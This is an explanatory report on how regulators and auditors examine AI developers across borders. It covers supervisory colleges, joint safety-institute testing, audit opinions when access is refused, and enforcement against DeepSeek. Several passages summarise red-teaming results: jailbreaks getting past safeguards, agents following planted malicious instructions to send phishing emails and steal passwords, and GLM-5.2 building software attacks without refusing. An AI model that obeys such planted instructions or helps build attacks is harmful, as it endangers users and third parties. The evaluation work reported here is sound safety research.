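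BCCI's college of supervisors had failed to stop the bank's fraud, and colleges became common only after the 2008 financial crisis exposed similar gaps in supervision. Landsbanki, an Icelandic bank, had taken deposits from about 300,000 British savers under the name Icesave. It took them through a branch, so Iceland was mainly responsible for supervising it. When the bank collapsed, British savers depended on a regulator and a deposit-guarantee fund in a country of about 320,000 people.

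EU law now requires the supervisors of a cross-border bank to try to make joint decisions about its capital, as well as exchange information. The home supervisor writes a risk assessment of the whole group, and host supervisors contribute their assessments of the local subsidiaries. The college of supervisors then has four months to agree how much capital the group and each subsidiary need. If it can't agree, the home supervisor decides for the group, but each host still decides for the subsidiary in its own country. The European Banking Authority can settle some disputes.

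A college for the invented group might include American, Emirati, Singaporean and EU officials. Each host country could get its local company's training logs and power readings, and the college could add up the compute figures of 7.0, 2.0 and 0.6×10^25 FLOP without any official entering another country. It could also compare the hash of the checkpoint that left the Emirates with the hash of the one that arrived in Singapore.

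AI still has no home supervisor to chair such a college, and confidentiality is a further obstacle. Banking laws let supervisors share confidential information with other supervisors who have a similar duty to protect it. Article 78 of the AI Act allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators, but only under an arrangement that adequately protects it. An AI college would need such an arrangement before its members could do much beyond general discussion. Developers would also want a promise that BIS would not use material collected for a safety review to investigate their chips.

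### Joint tests by AI safety institutes

Government safety institutes have begun to work together on testing. Ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and the EU, launched a network in November 2024 that is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

In the network's first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 on its general knowledge, its ability to answer from a supplied text, and its performance in several languages. They found that small differences in how each institute ran the model could change the results. This makes a foreign test harder to rely on, because a lower score might come from the settings rather than the model.

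Singapore and Japan led the second exercise, which tested models from Mistral and Google in ten languages, including Farsi, Swahili and Telugu. Safeguards were usually somewhat weaker outside English, and the models were most vulnerable to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round the safeguards. The institutes also found that they could not rely entirely on another AI model to grade the answers, and needed native speakers to check them. In this exercise, working with foreign institutes produced better evidence than one country could have gathered alone.

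A third exercise, in 2025, tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks. It was mainly meant to improve testing methods, and its results don't establish whether the models are safe. The first two exercises used models with downloadable weights, so the institutes didn't have to negotiate access with a developer in another country, which is the hardest part of testing a closed model such as Mythos.

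The American and British institutes tested closed models together in late 2024, first a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, before its release, and then OpenAI's o1. Each institute ran its own tests, and they published the results jointly. Claude solved 32.5% of the American institute's 40 cybersecurity challenges, compared with 35% for the best of the other models. On the British institute's apprentice-level challenges, it solved 36%, compared with 29% for the best of the others. Whether a regulator would have ranked Claude first therefore depended on which institute's results it used.

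Both institutes bypassed Claude's built-in safeguards. A third country can be much more confident in a conclusion that two teams reach with different methods than in either team's score.

### Britain's agreements with American developers

Britain has no law that makes developers submit models for testing, so its AI Security Institute works through voluntary agreements. Its American counterpart signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 for access to major models before and after release, and planned to work with the British institute on feedback to the companies. The British government later signed its own memorandums with both companies. These are statements of intent that a court would not enforce.

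Voluntary access works well when a developer values the institute's advice. But another regulator can place little reliance on it, because early access to one version of a model, as with Mythos, does not guarantee access to the next.

To use a British test of the invented parent's model, the European Commission would need the hash, the prompts, the full results and a list of anything the parent had asked the institute to leave out. The institute may have promised to keep some of this confidential, and developers might share less with it if they knew their regulator would read the results. The Commission could instead ask the parent, under Article 91 of the AI Act, for any outside test reports it had received. This would be simpler, provided the institute had given the parent a full report.

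### Assurance levels and recognition of foreign auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance that would help an examiner judge a foreign audit. They recommend the lowest as a starting point for developers of advanced models generally, and the second as a near-term goal for those closest to the frontier. At the second level, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at the company as a whole. A Singapore report at the lowest level might support a claim about one model's behaviour, but an examiner shouldn't use it to conclude that the affiliate had no undeclared training runs.

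A level means little unless someone checks that auditors apply it properly, so Brundage and colleagues also propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. This non-profit body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. They want auditors to disclose their financial ties to developers, and they want waiting periods for staff who move between the two. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a developer to shop around for a lenient auditor. These rules would be especially useful across borders, because a foreign examiner is less likely to know about an auditor's business connections.

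California's AB 1405 would have set up a more modest system, a state register of AI auditors with a way for the public to report misconduct. A foreign regulator could have used the register to identify an auditor. But the bill as originally proposed did not require auditors to pass an examination, so registration would not have been evidence that they could reconstruct a training run. The register also would not have obliged Singapore or the EU to accept an auditor's report.

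To rely on another country's auditors and regulators, governments need to recognise each other's systems. Singer and colleagues expect that many governments, before allowing a model's use, will want confidence that its developer has tested it properly. If each government repeated every test, developers would face dozens of similar examinations, and small countries might not have the staff to run any. Under Article 39 of the EU's AI Act, foreign bodies can certify high-risk AI systems for the EU market if their country has an agreement with the EU, but the article does not cover audits of general-purpose models.

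Drug regulation has a good precedent. Under a 2017 agreement, the United States and the EU accept each other's inspections of medicine factories in their own territories. American officials had to assess each EU member state's inspectorate first, and they finished recognising the member states for human medicines in July 2019. They can still inspect a European factory themselves if they see a reason to. AI regulators could begin with something narrow, such as chip counts, where two inspectors should get the same answer, and leave safety judgements until they have comparable methods.

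Formal recognition can hide large differences in access. In January 2011 the European Commission declared China's system of audit oversight equivalent to the EU's. That same year, American officials were in Beijing asking to be allowed to inspect Chinese audit firms at all. The Commission had compared the two systems' rules, while the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, wanted to check whether particular auditors had done their work.

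The United States and China are much further from recognising each other's AI examiners. They held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and in September 2026 they agreed to a new dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, but announced no inspections. This is closer to the 2011 delegation in the audit dispute than to the 2022 agreement. If the invented group's research affiliate were in Shanghai, the dialogue's most useful result would be a limited protocol like the one for audit firms. It would let American examiners choose training runs, read the complete logs in Hong Kong and interview the engineers.

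## When access is refused or incomplete

Some examinations end without evidence the examiner needed, because a company refuses entry, a government forbids disclosure or the logs no longer exist. Financial auditors call this a scope limitation. The examiner then has to work out what the remaining evidence supports and report it so that nobody mistakes it for a clean result.

### The auditor's choices

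IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 705* (2026), the Irish audit regulator's version of an international standard, covers what auditors do when they lack evidence. The auditor has to judge how much an undetected error could affect the accounts. If the possible error is large enough to matter but confined to one part of the accounts, the auditor gives a qualified opinion, which approves the accounts "except for the possible effects" of the missing evidence. If the possible error is pervasive, meaning it could affect many parts of the accounts or a single part that makes up a substantial proportion of them, the auditor disclaims, which means giving no opinion.

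The standard's two model reports on foreign or jointly owned companies illustrate the difference between a qualified opinion and a disclaimer. In one, a foreign company in which the group has a stake denies the auditor access to its financial information, managers and auditors, and the auditor qualifies the opinion. In the other, the auditor can't reach the managers or auditors of a joint venture, and disclaims an opinion because the venture represents over 90% of the group's net assets.

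An auditor needs evidence of an error to give an adverse opinion, which states that the accounts are wrong. A refusal of access may be suspicious, but it doesn't prove that a company broke a rule.

If a visit is blocked but the auditor can get enough evidence another way, there is no scope limitation and the auditor can still give a clean opinion. If managers are blocking the evidence, the auditor must ask them to stop, then tell the board and look for alternatives. If these steps fail and the possible error is pervasive, the auditor must withdraw from the audit where this is legal and practicable, and otherwise disclaim an opinion.

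Who refused access mostly affects how far the auditor trusts the rest of the evidence. If the Singapore landlord turns the auditor away to protect its other customers, the affiliate may have nothing to hide. If the affiliate asked the landlord to refuse, the auditor should reconsider the risk of fraud in everything else the group has supplied. A Chinese order under Decree 835 would be outside the company's control, like a government's seizure of accounting records, which the standard gives as an example. But the evidence would still be missing, and the company's lack of fault wouldn't justify a clean opinion.

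An auditor's withdrawal is especially risky in AI audits because the public may never learn of it. An auditor who leaves an Irish company must generally notify the country's audit regulator, IAASA, within a month and give the reason. AI auditors have no such body to notify, so their contracts should let them publicly disclose that they withdrew and why. Otherwise a developer could dismiss one auditor after another until it found one who asked for less access.

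### If Singapore refuses entry

Suppose the Singapore affiliate refuses to let the auditor into the data centre or see its job logs. The auditor wants to know whether the group used more than 10^26 FLOP, California's threshold, to train its model, and assumes that the law counts the three companies' compute together. The parent and the Emirati subsidiary declared a total of 9.0×10^25 FLOP, which the auditor accepts for this example, leaving aside the unexplained capacity in the Emirates. The group therefore exceeded the threshold only if the Singapore affiliate used more than 1.0×10^25 FLOP.

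At 40% utilisation, the affiliate's 2,000 chips could perform little more in 90 days than the 0.6×10^25 FLOP it declared. The group's total would be about 9.6×10^25 FLOP, so the auditor can rule out a total above the threshold without access to the site. In a year, the same chips could perform about 2.5×10^25 FLOP, which could bring the total to 11.5×10^25, so the auditor can't rule out a breach.

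The length of the lease determines whether the chips could have performed 1.0×10^25 FLOP, which would take about 146 days at 40% utilisation. A single page confirming the lease dates could therefore be more useful than a tour of the racks. The parent may have a copy of the lease in California, or the landlord may agree to confirm the dates even though it won't allow a visit.

The 90-day result depends on some assumptions that the auditor has to check:

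- The affiliate used only the 2,000 chips it declared. It would need about 3,250 to reach 1.0×10^25 FLOP in 90 days, so the landlord's invoices don't have to be exact to be useful.
- Utilisation was below about 65%, which is likely for a large training run.
- The affiliate trained with 16-bit numbers. With 8-bit numbers and the same 40% utilisation, it could have performed about 1.2×10^25 FLOP, which would put the group just over the threshold.

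The last assumption is the weakest. The auditor could look for the number format in the training code if the parent has a copy. Without the code or some other evidence, the auditor can't give a clean conclusion even for the 90 days.

### Wording the conclusion

An AI audit usually covers several claims, and a refusal of access can affect them differently, so the auditor should reach a separate conclusion on each.

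| Claim | Evidence | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The group used less than 10^26 FLOP | The lease lasted 90 days and the code confirms 16-bit training | Clean, with the assumptions stated |
| The group used less than 10^26 FLOP | The lease lasted a year and the affiliate withheld the logs | Disclaimer |
| The group has 12,000 chips | The auditor counted 10,000 in the Emirates and none in Singapore | Qualified |
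| The group used less than 10^26 FLOP | Logs held by the parent show a total of 10.1×10^25 | Adverse |

Although Singapore has only 6% of the declared compute, a qualified conclusion is not enough for the threshold claim when the missing logs could reverse the answer.

The qualified conclusion on the chips could read:

> We conclude that the group's chip count is accurate, except for the possible effects of the refusal described below. The group declares 2,000 chips in Singapore, or 17% of its total. Its affiliate refused us entry and did not give us serial numbers, so we could not confirm that these chips exist or that there are no others at the site.

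The disclaimer on the threshold could read:

> We give no conclusion on whether the group used less than 10^26 FLOP to train the model. The Singapore affiliate rented 2,000 chips for a year and refused to show us its job logs. We estimate that these chips could have performed 2.5×10^25 FLOP. The other two companies declared 9.0×10^25 FLOP, so the total could be above the threshold.

Both texts state who refused and what the auditor could not check. IAASA's standard rules out softer phrases such as "subject to" because they are not clear or forceful enough. An auditor who disclaims an opinion must also report any other problem that would have changed it, so an auditor who disclaimed because of a refusal in Singapore would still have to report such a discrepancy in the Emirates.

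In a financial audit, an auditor who disclaims an opinion on the accounts as a whole can't approve individual parts of them in the same report, since readers might rely too much on those parts. This rule doesn't fit an audit of separate claims, but the risk is the same. A developer could advertise the auditor's clean opinion on its chip count in the Emirates and leave out the disclaimer on another claim. The contract should forbid the developer from publishing one conclusion without the others.

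The auditor should show the proposed wording to the parent's board before publishing. Directors who have ignored months of requests for the lease may provide it once they see that the auditor plans to issue a disclaimer.

### When a company discloses late

A company can also deprive an examiner of evidence by cooperating too late. Australia's 2026 inquiry into OpenAI's access to a portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, concerns late disclosure by a foreign company. In such cases, the examiner needs to establish when the access happened, when the company noticed it and when it told the authorities. If the company took a long time to report the access after noticing it, its lawyers as well as its engineers need to address the delay.

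Late disclosure can be as damaging as refusal, because many systems delete logs after a few weeks or months. If the developer hands over everything it still has, but the logs from the relevant week are gone, the auditor still has a scope limitation. The affected organisation may have its own logs, which are better evidence because the developer could not edit them. An examiner should ask both sides on the first day to preserve their records, before arguing about jurisdiction.

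### Testing open weights without permission

An examiner can test a model without the developer's help if anyone can download its weights. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's AI testing institute, has repeatedly tested Chinese models this way.

CAISI's first large study, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025), compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. With a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords.

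In the announcement, the American commerce secretary said the results showed American dominance. CAISI belongs to his department, so it is reasonable to want an independent check. Other laboratories can provide one by downloading the same weights and repeating the tests that use public benchmarks. They couldn't do this with a closed model unless its developer agreed.

Independent tests can also correct a developer's claims. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek's published results made its V4 Pro model look about as capable as American models released two months earlier, while CAISI's own tests put it about eight months behind. On a public set of science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 60%. The private test is better evidence because a developer can't train its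 model on questions it has never seen. CAISI also chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, so it could not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look worst.

In July 2026 CAISI tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, by downloading the weights and running them on its own cloud-based servers (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). It used a compressed version because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its own customers, and it checked the setup by reproducing some of Z.ai's published scores. The model's mathematics scores were 5 to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommended, so an examiner working without the developer could easily mistake a poor setup for a weak model.

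GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions about hacking. But it never refused in ten tasks that required it to develop working attacks on software. An examiner who had tried only the questions would have reported good safeguards.

These safeguard results apply to the downloaded model. CAISI did not test Z.ai's public service and warned that results there might differ. Z.ai could add a filter to its service that catches requests the model would accept. CAISI tested the American models with their developers' filters switched on, so the comparison is partly between a model without filters and models with them. The unfiltered model is still the relevant one for criminals who download the weights, and they can also remove its built-in refusals.

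Examiners have less freedom to test a model before its weights are public. Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, after its release on July 16, 2026 but before the planned release of its weights. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) report that the way the model was hosted limited them to a selection of cyber tests. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so real attacks would be harder.

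The institutes estimated Kimi K3's overall cyber ability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, on which Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Two weeks earlier, CAISI had reported 21.4% for GLM-5.2 on what appears to be the same benchmark. The difference between the two GLM-5.2 scores is too small to change the ranking, but a regulator shouldn't base a decision on a gap of two or three points.

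An examiner can't use any of these tests to determine which chips trained the model or in which country. The examiner also can't work out the training compute from the weights alone, because the file doesn't record the amount of training text. For that, the examiner has to rely on the developer's technical report or on people who worked there.

### Public services, suppliers and former staff

If the weights are closed, as in the invented group, the examiner can still test the public service as an ordinary customer. The examiner can also see who can use it, in which languages and under what privacy terms. The developer's terms may forbid some tests, and the developer can close the account, so a private examiner should get legal advice before trying to break the safeguards.

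Suppliers may have records that the company won't share. For the Singapore affiliate, these include the landlord's invoices, the electricity bills and the shipping papers for the servers. A regulator with power over a supplier can order it to produce them, while a private auditor can only ask. A supplier may want to protect a good customer, and its contract may forbid disclosure. The auditor should therefore ask the parent to sign a release for each supplier. If the parent refuses, the auditor can note this in the report.

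Former employees can say when a training run began and how many chips it used, and they no longer need the company's permission to meet an auditor. But they may still have confidentiality duties, and those who worked in China could face prosecution for revealing state secrets. Some also hold a grudge or own shares in a competitor. An auditor should interview them separately and use what they say to find documents or check a declared figure. Asking them to bring copied files would put them at legal risk and could make the evidence unusable.

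If two former engineers independently remembered that the Singapore chips were busy from January to October, the auditor still couldn't calculate the exact compute. But the 90-day explanation would be hard to believe, and the auditor would have good reason to disclaim an opinion on the threshold.

### Italy blocks DeepSeek

Data protection authorities dealt with an uncooperative foreign AI company before AI regulators did. On January 28, 2025, the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected, why and on what legal basis, whether it stored the data in China, and what information it used to train its models. The Garante gave the company 20 days to answer (Garante, *AI*, 2025).

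DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that it had removed its app from the Italian app stores, and that the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, did not apply to it. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the regulator, the Garante, called the reply wholly insufficient.

On January 30 the Garante's staff confirmed that the app was gone from Apple's and Google's stores, but found that people who had already registered could still use the website. According to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), DeepSeek was therefore offering its service to people in Italy, and the GDPR applied. The Garante cited several breaches, including DeepSeek's failure to cooperate and its lack of a representative in the EU. It ordered the company to stop processing the data of people in Italy immediately, and left the investigation open.

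The whole exchange took two days. The Garante could test the company's main claim with an ordinary web browser, so it needed no foreign evidence to establish jurisdiction. DeepSeek's training data was much harder to examine, and a ban could not answer the questions about it. The order was addressed to the two Chinese companies behind DeepSeek, so whether the website stopped serving Italians depended largely on them. The threat of criminal penalties would have worried a company with managers in Italy more than one managed from China.

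### Germany turns to the app stores

On May 6, 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek to either meet the legal conditions for sending Germans' data to China, stop the transfers or withdraw its app from German stores. DeepSeek did not comply. Matussek reports in *Apple, Google told DeepSeek app is illegal in Germany* that Kamp could have fined the company but chose not to because she could not have enforced the fine in China. She tried instead to act through companies that did have offices in the EU.

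On June 27, the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection reported the DeepSeek app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act. She based her claim that the GDPR applied on publicly visible evidence, such as the app's German description in the app stores and its German-language option (Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection, 2025). DeepSeek's privacy terms said that it stored users' data in China, and the company had not convinced her that the data had the same protection there as in the EU.

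The notice obliged Apple and Google to review the app, but not to remove it. The app was still available in August. Google said it didn't intend to remove it, and Apple had not responded, according to Pulse-Z's *Berlin pushes back*. Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* questions whether app stores should have to judge complicated data protection disputes. The objection is fair, because Apple and Google had no more access to DeepSeek's servers than the commissioner did. A binding order from a court or regulator would have left less to their judgement.

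### South Korea suspends downloads

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission got further with DeepSeek, to which it sent questions at the end of January 2025. The company appointed a local representative and admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean privacy law when it launched the service. On February 15, DeepSeek followed the commission's recommendation and suspended new downloads in South Korea. People who already had the app could still use it, and the website stayed open.

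In April the commission reported that DeepSeek had sent users' data to companies in China and the United States without the users' consent, and had also sent the text of their prompts to Volcano Engine, a Chinese cloud company linked to ByteDance. DeepSeek said it had stopped sending the prompts on April 10, and the commission told it to delete those already transferred. DeepSeek revised its privacy policy, and downloads resumed on April 28 after a suspension of about ten weeks.

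The commission therefore obtained information and changes from DeepSeek, which had told Italy the law did not apply. The suspension may not have been the main reason, since the company had begun to cooperate beforehand. The commission could not easily confirm that a company in Beijing had deleted the prompts, so an audit report should attribute that claim to the company rather than present it as a finding.

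### Comparing the responses

A regulator that is refused access can respond in several ways, which differ in how quickly they work, how much they harm users and whether they can hurt a company with no assets to seize in the regulator's country.

| Response | Speed | Cost to users | Effect on a company with no local assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | Months or years | Little | Weak, unless it wants to keep doing business there |
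| Market ban | Days or weeks | They lose the service | Strong if it needs the market, weak if people already have the weights |
| Loss of chip licences | Weeks or months | Little at first | Strong if it still needs the chips |
| Adverse inference | As long as the main case takes | None directly | Settles a disputed fact, but needs another penalty behind it |

Fines are slow because a company has the right to defend itself. Under the European Commission's procedural rules for the AI Act, a developer has at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings before the Commission can fine it. Once a fine is final, the Commission has five years to collect it, not counting any time during which a court has suspended payment. The parent in the invented group has no EU office, but it has European customers. A court might be able to seize the money that the hospital in Lyon owes it, but there would be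 little to seize if the parent takes payment in advance.

A ban can work within days, but it harms people who did nothing wrong. When the American export order cut off Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, foreign customers lost access for weeks. That order was not a punishment for refusing an audit, but a ban imposed for that reason would affect users in the same way. President Macron of France warned that a country able to "turn off the switch" overnight would harm its own AI companies as well as their customers, National Law Review reports. A European regulator that banned a model without notice would invite the same complaint.

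The threat of losing licences can put pressure on companies that need something from the regulator's country besides customers. BIS uses the Unverified List in this way, and the threat of delisting had a similar effect on Chinese companies that needed American investors. The EU has no comparable control over the supply of advanced chips, so in the case of the invented group, only the United States could use this threat.

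To draw an adverse inference is to assume that withheld evidence would have counted against whoever withheld it. The EU's Foreign Subsidies Regulation contains a version of this. If a company doesn't cooperate, the Commission can decide on the facts available, and the result may be worse for the company than if it had cooperated. In the Singapore case, a regulator with this power could assume that the chips ran at 40% utilisation for the whole year and that the group's total was 11.5×10^25 FLOP. The affiliate could disprove this at any time by producing its logs.

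The regulator should infer no more than the missing evidence could have shown. Two thousand chips could not have performed 10^26 FLOP in that year under any of the assumptions above, so the regulator should not assume that they did. It should also be cautious if a foreign law actually prevented disclosure, since the company would then be penalized for its government's decision. The AI Act has no general rule for drawing such inferences, but the European Commission's procedural rules include a narrow one. If a company doesn't identify and justify its confidentiality claims when asked, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential.

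A private auditor can't draw an adverse inference in this sense, because an auditor's job is to report what the evidence supports. A regulator sometimes has to decide a case without enough evidence.

### Whether exclusion ends access

The main objection to a ban is that it may end whatever access the regulator had. A developer that no longer sells in Europe has little reason to answer the Commission's questions and none to pay for a European audit. It may close its local office and dismiss its representative. The regulator would then know less about a model that could still harm Europeans from outside the market.

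Italy's experience partly supports the objection. DeepSeek had already removed its app from Italian app stores when it told the Garante that EU law did not apply, so the threat of losing the market had little force. That threat would also have little force against a laboratory that makes its money at home and publishes its weights for free.

The argument for excluding companies that refuse inspection is that a regulator that never excludes anyone will soon have little access anyway. If one developer can refuse an inspection and continue selling, its competitors will ask why they should accept one. After a ban, the regulator can also still examine open weights and suppliers' records and interview former staff, because none of this requires the company's consent. South Korea's case suggests that a limited suspension can even keep a company talking, because the company still has something to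 regain.

Both arguments favour a gradual response. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the AI Office can open a structured dialogue with a developer before requesting access, and a formal request must state the fines for refusing. If the parent still withheld the Singapore logs, the Commission could stop it from taking on new European customers but give existing ones, such as the hospital, time to find another supplier. The decision should name the exact records that would end the suspension, which in this case might be only the lease, the job logs and the landlord's power readings. If the company refused even those, it would be fairly clear that letting sales continue would not have given the regulator much evidence.

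That approach is too slow if the model poses an immediate danger. The Commission can then use its interim powers to keep the model off the market, though it may learn less about the model afterwards.
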